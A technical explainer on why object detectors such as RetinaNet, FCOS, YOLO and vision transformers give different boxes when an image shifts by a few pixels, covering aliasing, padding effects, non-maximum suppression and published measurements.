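| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
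| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

Without the blur, the bright pixel would vanish in the first case and survive in the second. With it, the kept values add up to 8 both times. Then comes the nonlinearity, the function that networks apply to each value between convolutions, and it brings the problem back: the feature is absent at one phase and strong at the other. (The usual function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. With a bias of −5 it would leave a 1 instead of the 6, but the effect is the same.)

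A detector has a problem even before the last row, because it reads each grid point separately instead of adding up the grid. The third row contains two 4s in one case and a single 6 in the other. Both are samples of the same smooth bump, so a well-trained detector could still locate the bump's centre. After the last step it can't, because one of the two rows is empty.

A second blur after the nonlinearity would not help. The supplement to *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2021) starts from the fact that a function applied to each value separately gives the same result before or after the stride, the step that discards values. We can therefore treat the ReLU as if it acted on the full-size grid, where it cuts off smooth curves and leaves sharp corners. These corners contain detail too fine for the stride that follows. A blur after the stride is equivalent to a full-size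 filter with gaps in it, which lets fine detail through.

The same supplement shows that a shift also changes the result for a smooth wave that already satisfies the sampling theorem, so sharp corners are not the whole explanation. For a 16-pixel cycle and a stride of 2, its formulas give eight kept values that add up to zero at either phase. After the ReLU, they add up to 2.41 at one phase and 2.61 at the other, because three samples are positive in the first case and four in the second. Blur filters reduce the sensitivity of real networks to shifts, but for these reasons they cannot guarantee equivariance.

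### Why training does not remove the problem

A network could in principle learn smooth features that avoid most aliasing. Training usually includes data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or shifted copies of each image. This seems to encourage smooth features, but Azulay and Weiss found that it makes networks stable mainly on images that resemble the training set.

They attribute this to the predictable way photographers frame their subjects. In ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most classifiers train on, nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can classify all of these correctly at every offset used in training, yet its output can still change when a small terrier in the corner of a room shifts slightly.

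To test this, they measured how closely the features of each test image matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even though the test used the same kind of cropping as the training. Smaller pictures were also more sensitive. When they shrank the photographs and pasted them onto a black background, the shift changed the label about 10% of the time for pictures around 220 pixels across, close to the usual input size, and about 30% of the time at 100 pixels.

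These experiments used classifiers, but Manfredi and Wang saw something similar in detectors. Of the three they compared, only CenterNet was trained with extensive augmentation, including random crops, and it was the most sensitive to a one-pixel shift. This shows that augmentation is not sufficient to prevent the sensitivity, though it may still help, since the three detectors also differ in other ways.

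Much larger training sets have not solved the problem either. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models trained on up to billions of images, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They shifted each image as a slight turn of the camera would, with a new column of pixels entering on one side. Then they used the model's features to find the closest match among 1,300 other images of the same class. For about 40% of images, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match.

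That test is demanding because it counts the worst shift and all the pictures show the same kind of thing. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's closest match for about 15% of images and its predicted label for only 2.4%. For detection, the features matter more than a single label for the whole image because the detector has to compute positions from them.

### From one grid point to the next

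The head, the part of the detector that turns features into boxes, also has difficulties because its grid points stay fixed while the object moves between them. In an FCOS-style head, each grid point predicts its distances to the four edges of the box, divided by the stride, as *Object discovery and representation networks* (2022) describes. For the car with the box (200, 300, 260, 340) and a grid point at (228, 316) on a grid with a stride of 8, the distances to the left, top, right and bottom edges are 28, 16, 32 and 24 pixels, so the correct outputs are 3.5, 2, 4 and 3. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, the correct outputs become 3.375, 2, 4.125 and 3.

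The head has to produce this change of one eighth from features that aliasing has also changed. On a grid with a stride of 128, the change required for a one-pixel shift is less than 0.01. An output error of 0.05 moves the edge of a box by 0.4 pixels on the finest grid and by 6.4 pixels on the coarsest. But objects on the coarsest grid are usually hundreds of pixels wide, so the error reduces their IoU only slightly.

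A shift can also change which grid point should detect an object. The original YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) divides a 448-pixel-wide image into a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each 64 pixels across. Its rule is particularly strict, because only the cell that contains the object's centre should detect it. That cell gives the centre's horizontal position as a fraction of the cell's width. If the centre is 255 pixels from the left of the image, the fourth cell should give a fraction of 0.98. If the centre moves one pixel to the right, the fifth cell should detect the object instead, with a fraction of 0.00.

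In practice, YOLO does not switch this cleanly. Redmon and colleagues write that several cells can detect an object near a cell border, which produces duplicate boxes. Their network is also a special case because its last two layers are fully connected, with separate weights for every position, so even a shift by exactly one cell is not guaranteed to move the boxes by the same amount. *Multi-Grid Redundant Bounding Box Annotation for Accurate Object Detection* (2022) criticises the reliance on a single cell and proposes training neighbouring cells to detect the object as well.

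During training, RetinaNet uses overlap to choose which anchors should detect an object. An anchor box is a positive example if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 and background if its IoU is below 0.4. Training ignores the anchors in between. If a square anchor 32 pixels wide is shifted 10 pixels horizontally from a square object of the same size, the IoU is 22/42, or 0.52, and the anchor is positive. At 11 pixels the IoU is 0.49 and training ignores the anchor. At 14 pixels the IoU is 0.39 and the anchor is background.

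Manfredi and Wang suggest that a one-pixel shift can turn a positive anchor negative and its negative neighbour positive. In this example, the ignored range prevents such a sudden change. FCOS has no such range. *LLA* (2021) explains that FCOS labels a grid point positive if it lies within a fixed radius of the object's centre and the object's size suits the grid. Every other point is negative, so a one-pixel shift can change a point's label.

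These rules assign the car to a grid point only during training. But the network learns from them to give high scores on one side of a boundary and low scores on the other, so its scores on a new image can still change steeply as an object crosses the boundary.

It is not clear how much reassignment contributes to the violations. Manfredi and Wang tested this by giving CenterNet an output grid as fine as the input image, and its sensitivity hardly fell. A finer output grid does not remove aliasing from the backbone, so the result fits the view that much of the problem arises earlier in the network.

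### How a small change in score selects another box

The detector usually predicts boxes for the same car from several grid points and uses their scores to choose which box to return. FCOS multiplies each class score by a "centre-ness" score, which, according to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), reflects how close the grid point is to the object's centre. The centre of the car's box is at x = 230, so the grid point at 228 is closer than the one at 236. After a three-pixel shift, the centre is at 233 and the point at 236 is closer. If the boxes from these two points differ slightly, the detector may now return the one from 236 instead.

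NMS selects the final boxes, so a tiny change in score can visibly change the output by changing which box is kept. If the earlier steps were exactly equivariant, NMS would not cause any violations, because shifting all boxes together changes neither their overlaps nor the order of their scores.

Suppose the detector proposes two boxes for the car, (200, 300, 260, 340) with a score of 0.71 and (206, 300, 268, 340) with a score of 0.70. Their IoU is 0.79. RetinaNet's NMS removes the lower-scoring of two boxes if their IoU is above 0.5, so only the first box remains. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, both boxes move correctly, but each score changes by 0.01, to 0.70 for the first and 0.71 for the second. The detector now returns (207, 300, 269, 340) instead of (201, 300, 261, 340). The IoU between these two boxes is again 0.79, which is a violation at a tolerance of 0.9.

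The same small change can make the detector miss a person in a crowd. Suppose the detector predicts three boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, with left edges at 0, 28 and 56. The outer boxes fit two people standing close together, and the middle box covers part of each person. The middle box has an IoU of 0.56 with each outer box, and the outer boxes have an IoU of 0.28 with each other. If the left box has the highest score, it eliminates the middle one, and the detector reports both people. If the middle box has the highest score, it eliminates both outer boxes, and the detector reports only one person.

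The IoU threshold can have a similar effect even when the order of the scores stays the same. With a threshold of 0.5, if the IoU between two boxes falls from 0.51 to 0.49, NMS no longer removes the second box, and an extra detection appears. RetinaNet also discards any box that scores below 0.05 before NMS begins.

Detectors without NMS still have to choose among candidate boxes. CenterNet does this by finding local peaks in its score map. Manfredi and Wang suggest that this simpler method may be worse at keeping the best box, which could help explain why CenterNet was the most sensitive of the detectors they tested. Newer models that can run without NMS, such as YOLO26, also need one grid point to score higher than its neighbours.

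### Why vision transformers are not exempt

Many recent detectors use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional backbone. A transformer divides the image into square patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers then update every token with a weighted mixture of the others. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) examines these parts separately. Attention over the whole image preserves equivariance, because if the tokens change places, the outputs change places in the same way. The violations come from the steps around it.

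**Patch embedding.** Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that converting patches into tokens is mathematically a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. With 16-pixel patches, the network goes from a stride of 1 to 16 in one step, so there are 256 sampling phases. When the image shifts one pixel to the right, every patch loses a column of pixels on its right and gains one on its left, so all the tokens can change. Only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels produce the same tokens in new places.

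**Windowed attention.** Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation for large images, so designs such as Swin restrict attention to small windows, which are fixed to the frame. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) points out that any shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which tokens share a window. With 4-pixel patches and windows seven patches wide, the shift has to be a multiple of 28 pixels. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which the paper proves is another strided convolution. If it halves the grid three times and the windows remain seven tokens wide, the last windows cover 224 pixels and equivariance is exact only for shifts that are multiples of 224 pixels, a stricter condition than RetinaNet's.

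**Position encoding.** Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about where each token is. The original design learns a separate list of numbers for each place in the frame and adds it to the token there. When the car moves to the next patch, its token receives different numbers, so the detector is not exactly equivariant even when the shift is a whole patch.

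Swin instead uses the distance between two tokens in the same window, as *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes. Ding and colleagues say this relative encoding does not preserve equivariance, while Michaeli and Soudry say it does for shifts by whole tokens. The kind of shift probably explains the disagreement. Ding and colleagues work with cyclic shifts, in which the last column of the image reappears as the first. Two neighbouring tokens can then end up at opposite ends of the row, which changes the distance between them. In an ordinary shift, tokens that stay in the frame stay the same distance apart.

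Michaeli and Soudry also show that several parts that work for whole-token shifts, including the nonlinearities and the usual normalisation layers, fail for shifts of a fraction of a token. A one-pixel shift is one of these, since it is only a sixteenth of a 16-pixel patch.

Tests on classifiers show the combined effect. Ding and colleagues trained two standard vision transformers and a windowed design called Twins, then compared the labels each model gave to images and to shifted copies of them. The labels matched about 86% of the time for the standard models and 91% for Twins. A shift of a few pixels could lower Twins' accuracy from 80.6% to 62.4%.

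Michaeli and Soudry describe vision transformers as more sensitive to shifts than standard convolutional networks, but training also matters. When Shifman and Weiss shifted images randomly by one pixel, the closest match stayed the same for 71% of images with a plain vision transformer, 76% with ResNet-50 (a common convolutional backbone), and 85% with DINOv2 (a transformer trained on far more data).

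## Why does an object's place in the frame matter?

In RetinaNet, moving a car 128 pixels to the right leaves the sampling phase unchanged on every grid. The predicted box may still not move by exactly 128 pixels, because the way each layer handles the edge of the image leaves traces that give later layers information about how far away the edge is.

### How the border spreads inwards

A filter three values wide needs a neighbour on each side, but the first and last values in a row have only one. Most networks fill the gap with zeros. This zero padding keeps the output as wide as the input, but it also marks the border. For example, take a blank row of seven 1s and a filter that adds each value to its two neighbours:

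| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| After two layers | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 |
| After three layers | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 |

The input contains no object or pattern, yet after three layers each value depends on its distance from the nearest end. This edge effect spreads inwards by one grid point per layer, so on a grid with a stride of 16, five more layers carry it another 80 pixels into the image. In two dimensions it spreads from all four sides. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) gives the example of a 5×5-pixel patch, where two layers of 3×3 filters leave only the centre pixel unaffected.

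The border also lets a filter respond to an object on one side of the frame but not the other. A filter that copies each value from its right-hand neighbour turns 0 0 0 0 0 9 into 0 0 0 0 9 0. But it turns 9 0 0 0 0 0 into six zeros, because the 9 moves off the end. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to detect whether a patch was in the top left or bottom right of an image. Although the network kept only the largest value in its feature map, which should discard all information about position, it classified every image correctly.

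Kayhan and van Gemert then put wider and wider black borders around such images. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions even when they were 128 pixels from the edge. In a 224-pixel-wide image, the usual size for classifiers, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

Networks trained for other purposes also carry this information. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze trained classifiers and added one small layer that had to output the same left-to-right gradient for every photograph. The gradient does not depend on the picture, so the layer can succeed only if the features contain position. The correlation between output and gradient was 0.01 when the layer used only the pixels, 0.74 with features from VGG-16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152. Within VGG-16, it rose from 0.10 for the first stage to 0.66 for the fifth, as expected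 from the table of 1s. Removing VGG-16's padding lowered the overall correlation from 0.74 to 0.38.

To find out whether networks rely on position when the task doesn't require it, Kayhan and van Gemert used pictures of a red and a green block side by side. The network had to say which colour was on the left. In the training images, red-left pairs were always near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it:

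| Treatment of the border | Same heights as in training | Heights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (values from the opposite edge) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution (extra zeros, larger output) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 8.4% means that the zero-padded network had mostly learned the blocks' vertical position instead of their order. Vertical position perfectly predicted the correct answer in the training images, so the experiment shows that networks can take this shortcut but not how often they do so on real photographs.

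Removing the padding made the dependence on height worse, because some of the filter's weights are then never applied to the pixels at the edge. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight to be applied to every pixel, and here it removed the dependence entirely. But Islam and colleagues found that the same amount of padding in their added layer made position easier to recover. The two results probably differ because Kayhan and van Gemert's network keeps only the largest value in each map, whereas Islam and colleagues use every grid point, including those next to the zeros. A detector also uses every grid point, so full convolution is unlikely to stop the border from affecting its output.

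### A traffic light that disappeared

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a traffic-light detector's failure to its padding. The detector, a publicly available SSD model with a MobileNet backbone, found a small but visible light with a high score in one frame of a drive and missed it completely in the next. The main difference between the two frames was a small vertical shift as the car moved forward.

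When the researchers averaged the detector's feature maps over many road scenes, they saw straight lines that did not resemble anything on the road. To separate these lines from the scenery, they gave the detector an image made entirely of zeros:

1. The first layer's output was the same everywhere, because zero padding around an image of zeros makes no difference.
2. That output was no longer zero, since each layer also adds a constant, so the second layer's padding stood out. Its output differed from the rest along a border one pixel wide.
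3. The border grew thicker with each layer, and by the eighth it had turned into pronounced lines that were spreading inwards.
4. The 11th layer supplies the features from which the SSD predicts small objects, at 45 by 80 anchor positions. In a band near the top, these anchors had higher scores for "background" and lower scores for "traffic light" than the others, although the image was blank.

In a real road scene, a clearly visible light inside this band scored 7%, far below the cut-off for a detection. Moving the whole picture up or down so that the light left the band restored a high score. In test images with a single light at different positions throughout the frame, the detector also failed exactly where the band was.

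They then replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which fills the gap with the values nearest the edge. With this padding, the blank row of 1s becomes a row of 3s, including at both ends. The change removed most of the band, and the detector could find lights in the former blind spot. The scores still had a regular ripple, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to the fixed positions of the anchors. Detection also remained difficult at the right and bottom edges.

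Retraining the detector with mirror padding raised its AP50 from 49.6% to 57.0%, and its AP at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 from 3.7% to 8.4%. The original padding had therefore reduced accuracy as well as broken equivariance. These figures come from one detector and one set of road scenes, but Alsallakh and colleagues report similar problems in other detectors of small objects, such as faces and masks.

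### When one side gets more padding

In the blank-image test, the second layer's values were lower than the rest at the left border and higher at the other three borders. Alsallakh and colleagues trace such asymmetries to layers with a stride of 2, which can use the padding on one side and skip it on the other.

Suppose a filter three values wide moves in steps of two over a row of eight values, with one zero added at each end. The padded row has positions 0 to 9, with the zeros at 0 and 9. The filter covers positions 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, and another step would take it past the end, so it uses the left zero but not the right one. If the row has nine values, the right zero is at position 10, so a fifth step covers positions 8–10 and the filter uses both zeros.

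In general, a filter that produces m outputs covers 2m + 1 positions, while a row of n values has n + 2 positions after padding. The two are equal when

n = 2m − 1

so n has to be odd. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives n − 1 = 2(m − 1), which means that each layer halves the width minus one. For five such layers in a row, with an input width of w₀ and a final width of w₅,

w₀ − 1 = 32(w₅ − 1)

The input width and height must therefore each be 32a + 1 for some whole number a. A width of 225 shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, with equal padding on both sides at each step. A width of 224 shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and the left side gets one more zero than the right at each of the five steps. The 1280-pixel-wide photograph from the car's camera has the same problem, and adding one column of pixels would fix it.

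ResNet and MobileNet classifiers have five layers of this kind, and their standard input is 224 by 224 pixels. During training, their filters therefore process zeros more often at the top and left than at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filter near these layers was lopsided, which is another reason a network might respond differently to an image and its mirror image.

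When five classifiers were retrained on images of 225 by 225 pixels instead of 224 by 224, their filters became much more symmetric. The extra row and column had a constant value and were on randomly chosen sides, so they added no information about the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose for all five networks, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, with ResNet-50 going from 75.65% to 76.01%. These gains are small and are in classification accuracy, so they don't show how much a detector's boxes would improve.

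The right input size depends on the architecture. VGG shrinks its grids with unpadded pooling windows two values wide, so it needs a multiple of 32, such as 224.

*Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) includes these lessons in a guide for engineers who build SSD traffic-light detectors. The guide recommends mirror padding, an input size of a·2^d + 1 for d shrinking layers, and a test with a blank image to look for artefacts. It also rules out autonomous driving for the method, which cannot handle every traffic situation.

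### Are objects near the edge harder to detect?

Padding gives pixels at the edge less influence on the features. In a layer of 3×3 filters, a pixel in the middle of the image contributes to nine outputs and a corner pixel to only four. Alsallakh and colleagues note that this difference compounds over many layers.

Wloka and Tsotsos, in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, measured how an object's position in the frame affects Mask R-CNN, a successor of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. They pasted 284 cut-out objects into large photographs and cropped 800-by-800-pixel windows around them. They moved the window but kept the object fixed in the scene, so the object's position in the frame changed but its immediate surroundings did not.

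For objects 40 pixels long, the detection rate was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower within 75 pixels of the border, and lowest in the corners. This border area covers about a third of the image. For objects 144 pixels long, the rate dropped by less than two points even in a corner, presumably because much of a large object lies outside the affected area. When the detector did find an object, the IoU of its prediction hardly depended on position.

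Padding may not explain the whole drop, because an object near the edge also has less of its surroundings visible on one side. *Tiling and Stitching* gives more direct evidence of padding's effect by comparing the same kind of network with and without zero padding. The network labels every pixel of an aerial image, and zero padding increased its errors at the edges by as much as 35%.

Detectors also score lower near the border on standard test sets, but for a different reason. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided images into five zones, from an outer ring to a central rectangle, and calculated AP separately for the objects centred in each. All 13 models they tested on COCO did best in the centre and worst in the outer ring. GFocal, a one-stage detector, scored 43.8 in the centre and 31.1 in the outer ring, and DETR scored 45.7 and 29.8.

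Zheng and colleagues tested whether position itself caused the gap by cutting out almost 15,000 objects and placing them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. GFocal did no better in the central cell than in the others. Objects cut from the centre of a photograph were easier to detect than objects cut from the edges, wherever they were placed in the grid. Photographers point the camera at whatever interests them, and *HiddenObjects* (2026) confirms that objects in COCO and other common collections cluster near the centre. Most of the gap between zones therefore seems to come from which objects appear at the edges and how they look.

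This is consistent with Wloka and Tsotsos. The border effect was strong only for small objects close to the edge. Each cell in the black grid was 200 pixels wide, so the centres of even the outer cells were 100 pixels from the edge. Islam and colleagues also found that a black background resembles zero padding, so all nine positions in the grid had something like a border around them.

Uneven training can make detectors much more dependent on position. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) describes detectors whose training examples favoured the left or the right half of the frame. These detectors performed worse in the neglected half, but one still had an overall AP of 40.9, a score that did not reveal the problem. A fully equivariant detector would apply what it learned from one half equally to the other. The two halves of ordinary photographs contain much the same things,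 so the difference must come largely from position.

### When position is useful

Cars stand on roads and traffic lights usually hang above them, so when a camera is fixed to a vehicle, an object's height in the frame helps identify it. Kayhan and van Gemert propose a way to remove position information from networks, but they agree that a network should use position where it really distinguishes the classes.

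Red traffic lights are a good example, because detectors confuse them with the tail lights of cars, as Adkins and colleagues warn. Suppose a red spot could be either, and that what each looks like does not depend on its height in the frame. Bayes' rule then gives

P(light | look, height) / P(tail | look, height) = [P(look | light) / P(look | tail)] × [P(light | height) / P(tail | height)]

If the spot looks equally like both, the first factor on the right is 1, and only its height in the frame can distinguish them. Suppose 19 out of 20 such spots high in the frame are traffic lights, but only 1 in 20 near the bottom. The best scores for "traffic light" are then 0.95 high up and 0.05 near the bottom. A strictly equivariant detector must keep the same score when the whole picture moves, so it cannot use this difference.

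A detector that ignores absolute position can still use the rest of the scene. A traffic light is above the road and a tail light is on a car, even when the picture shifts. These relations also hold when the camera tilts because the car carrying it brakes or climbs a hill, whereas an object's height in the frame changes. Absolute position helps only when the surroundings don't make clear what the object is.

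Measurements of the value of position information are mixed. Islam and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using either zero padding or reflection padding, a form of mirror padding that carries less information about position. The average IoU was 74.0% with zero padding and 73.9% with reflection padding. The gap was wider in the outermost 5% of the image, where the scores were 72.6% and 71.9%. On photographs of surfaces and textures, where position should not help, reflection padding was better in all six comparisons, by one to three points. Mirror padding was also better in the traffic-light detector, even though the height of a light is informative, so the zeros harmed that detector more than any position information helped it.

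The blind spot does not reflect any fact about roads, since it appeared in a blank image and mostly disappeared with different padding. It was also too abrupt to come from knowledge about the scene. How often lights appear at a given height changes gradually, so a small shift should change the score only slightly, but this detector missed a light inside the band that it could find above and below the band. Height can help a detector decide whether a red spot is a traffic light, but it is no reason to place the box differently around the same light.

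Developers who want a detector to use position can supply it directly instead of relying on padding. Islam and colleagues describe earlier work that gives the network each point's coordinates as an extra input and reports better results on several tasks, including object detection. Such a detector may legitimately change its scores when the picture moves by hundreds of pixels. But a three-pixel shift hardly changes what can be inferred from an object's height in the frame, so losing a car after such a shift is still a fault.

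## How much do boxes change when the image is shifted?

Manfredi and Wang made the most direct measurement of how a tiny shift affects complete detectors. They calculated how much the AP of RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and the anchor-free CenterNet varied on COCO when they shifted images by at most one pixel on a black canvas.

| Detector | Gap between best and worst AP50 |
|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1 points |
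| Faster R-CNN | 6.4 points |
| CenterNet | 8.1 points |

The canvas always holds the complete photograph, so objects leaving the frame cannot explain these gaps.

### What a gap of five points means

The gap is the difference between the detector's results with the best shift for each photograph and its results with the worst, not the difference between two typical shifts. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs with one car in each, and the detector is run on four shifted copies of every photograph. It finds 92 of the cars in all four copies, six in three of the four, and two in none. With the best copy of each photograph it finds 98 cars, and with the worst it finds 92, so the gap is six points. With a randomly chosen copy of each photograph it finds 96.5 cars on average, and the total is usually within a car or two of that.

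Moving every photograph one pixel to the right could therefore leave the overall score almost unchanged, even though the detector misses different cars. This is one reason ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem. The gap between the best and worst totals also doesn't depend on how often the detector misses the six cars. If it found each of them in only one copy out of four, the best and worst totals would still be 98 and 92, but choosing copies at random would give an average of 93.5.

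Any combination of these shifts gives an AP50 between the two values, apart from the small error of the greedy search. The worst case still matters for a driving system, because the system cannot control where a car falls on the sampling grid.

### Larger shifts

Manfredi and Wang also tested RetinaNet with larger shifts on 100 images. The gap was 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel and 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15 pixels. The larger range also gave the search 256 copies of each photograph to choose from instead of four, and so more chances of finding an unusually good or bad one. The figures therefore don't show that a 15-pixel shift does more than three times as much damage.

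Shifman and Weiss measured both random and worst-case shifts for image classifiers, which helps to separate the two explanations. For ResNet-50, these are the shares of images whose label changed:

| Allowed shift | Random shift | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 pixels | 6.9% | 21.8% |
| 5 pixels | 7.6% | 25.9% |
| 9 pixels | 8.4% | 30.2% |

The worst case more than doubled, while the effect of a random shift grew by only about half. The same cause probably explains much of RetinaNet's increase from 6.2 to 21.5 points. Shifts of up to 15 pixels cover only a quarter of the 1,024 sampling phases of a grid with a stride of 32, so a larger range of shifts might widen the gap further.

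Azulay and Weiss got their figure of almost 30% for classifiers by applying a fixed one-pixel shift, without searching for a harmful one. However, they shrank the photographs and placed them on a larger canvas only during testing, so the networks had not trained on such images. That may be why their figure is so much higher than the 5.5% for ResNet-50.

### Aerial photographs

Azulay and Weiss attribute part of the sensitivity to the predictable way photographers frame their subjects. Aerial photographs are a useful comparison because the camera isn't aimed at individual objects, which can appear anywhere in the frame.

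Manfredi and Wang found that the AP50 gap on DOTA, a collection of aerial images, was still 4.8 to 5.8 points. This is close to the COCO results for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. If photographer's bias were the main cause, the gap should have been much smaller.

That result makes sense if sampling phase is the main cause. A photographer who centres a dog doesn't position it to the exact pixel, so ordinary photographs already show objects at every phase. Photographer bias affects an object's rough position, size and pose, none of which changes much when the image moves by one pixel.

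However, more varied positions could have a benefit that doesn't appear in the total. Many objects in aerial images are small, and a slight drift can push a small box's IoU below the 0.5 threshold.

### Two windows on the same scene

Zou and colleagues got a result that looks far worse when they ran Mask R-CNN on pairs of random windows from COCO images. On average, 65.1% of the boxes in one window had a counterpart in the other with an IoU above 0.9. For outlines, the figure was 62.9%.

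If the windows' positions were uniformly random, only about one pair in 1,000 would have the same sampling phase on a grid with a stride of 32. In nearly all the comparisons, therefore, both the phase and the scenery at the edges changed.

Much of the disagreement may come from small movements, because an IoU threshold of 0.9 is strict. A square box 100 pixels wide fails if it drifts 2.7 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The score does not distinguish this drift from a car that is no longer detected, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 35% of boxes moved slightly and how many disappeared.

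Zou and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepLab v3+, a network that labels every pixel. In the region that both windows shared, 95.5% of pixels kept their label on the PASCAL VOC dataset and 96.0% on the Cityscapes street scenes. These percentages are higher partly because most pixels lie well inside an object or the background, so their labels can stay the same even if the predicted edge of a car moves by several pixels. The same movement can make a box fail the test.

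The two detector studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Manfredi and Wang | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | 1 pixel in the main test | 64 pixels in each direction |
| Choice of shift | Best and worst for each image | Random |
| Boxes compared with | Hand-drawn boxes | The detector's boxes in the other window |
| Required IoU | At least 0.5 | Above 0.9 |
| Edge of the input | Black margin | Real scenery, different in each window |

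A pair of boxes can fail the second test without affecting the first. Suppose the car's true box is (200, 300, 260, 340) and the detector returns, in the same coordinates, (198, 300, 260, 340) for one window and (205, 300, 260, 340) for the other. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.97 and 0.92, so AP50 counts both as correct. But the IoU between the two boxes is 55/62, or 0.89, so they count as inconsistent.

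Conversely, a detector can have high consistency and still lose real objects. If it returns 20 boxes for one window and 19 of them have an almost identical counterpart in the other, its consistency is 95%. But if the twentieth box belonged to a real car, the detector has lost 5% of the cars. The 65.1% is therefore a better measure of how steady the boxes are, and the gaps of 5 to 8 points are a better measure of how much a detector's accuracy depends on luck.

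### Mapping every position

An average over thousands of images cannot show where in the frame a detector fails, so Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, draw a map for each object. NERO stands for "Non-Equivariance Revealed on Orbits", where an orbit is the set of all transformed copies of one image. Each point on the map represents one shift, and its brightness shows how well the detector did at that shift. A perfectly equivariant detector's map would have the same brightness everywhere.

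In one experiment, Faster R-CNN was trained on 128-by-128-pixel windows from COCO photographs, each containing a car, bottle, cup, chair or book. For testing, the window was moved by up to 64 pixels in each direction. All the windows lay inside the original photograph, so the shifted images needed no black margin.

The average map for a detector trained with the object only in the centre had a small bright spot in the middle and was dark elsewhere. A version trained with random shifts across the whole range had a wide, even plateau, and versions trained with smaller shifts fell in between. At a shift of 64 pixels, the object's centre lies on the edge of the window and half the object may be out of view, so some loss at the rim of the map is reasonable.

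Variety in the training positions matters for large shifts, but it did not make the detector fully stable. Even with the full range of training shifts, the map for one image had dark patches near the left edge. Zhao and colleagues compared a dark point with a bright one a small shift away. At both points the detector returned three boxes, one of which had an IoU of about 0.7 with the true box. Only the order of their confidences differed. The map reflects only the most confident box, so the point was dark where the good box ranked second.

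Zhao and colleagues also propose a version that needs no hand-drawn boxes. It moves the boxes from all the shifted images back to the original coordinates and averages them:

consensus(x) = average of T′⁻¹D(Tx) over all shifts T

Here T′⁻¹ undoes the shift of the box. If three shifts give left edges at 200, 201 and 205 after this step, the consensus edge is their average, 202. The map shows how far each box is from the consensus. For the image presented in the paper, this map closely resembled the one based on the true box. But an error that is the same at every position remains in the average, so this method misses it, as does any other shift test without labels.

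### Shifted text

Small shifts can severely affect text detectors, which draw boxes around words in photographs. Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022), in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, tested CRAFT, a network that scores each pixel for characters and for the links between them, then combines the scores into word boxes. They replaced its usual backbone with the smaller MobileNetV2, which halves the grid five times.

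They cut 33 windows from each test image, at horizontal offsets of up to 16 pixels either way, and excluded images in which any window cut off some of the text. Their score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Following Manfredi and Wang, they report the gap between the best and worst results:

| Test set | Ordinary score | Gap within 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ICDAR 2013 | 81.88% | 12.91 points |
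| ICDAR 2015 | 72.24% | 21.69 points |

Images in the second set contain more text, and the text is smaller. Common errors after a one-pixel shift were splitting single words into several boxes and drawing boxes around things that are not text. Training had included shifted, rotated and resized images, so augmentation did not remove the problem here either.

A simpler experiment rules out scenery as the cause. Glitzner and colleagues trained the network to find a white × on a black background, placing the × only at every fourth pixel, then tested it by moving the × one pixel at a time. The peak response varied between 0.4 and 1.0 and repeated every four pixels, the same spacing as in the training images, whereas an equivariant network would respond equally strongly at every position, including those missing from the training set. With a cut-off of 0.5, this network would alternately detect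 and miss the × as it moved across the image.

### Newer detectors

All these figures are for detectors designed from 2015 to 2019. Nobody seems to have published comparable box measurements for recent YOLO models, DETR-type detectors, or open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user names. The available evidence on these detectors is informal or concerns a related question.

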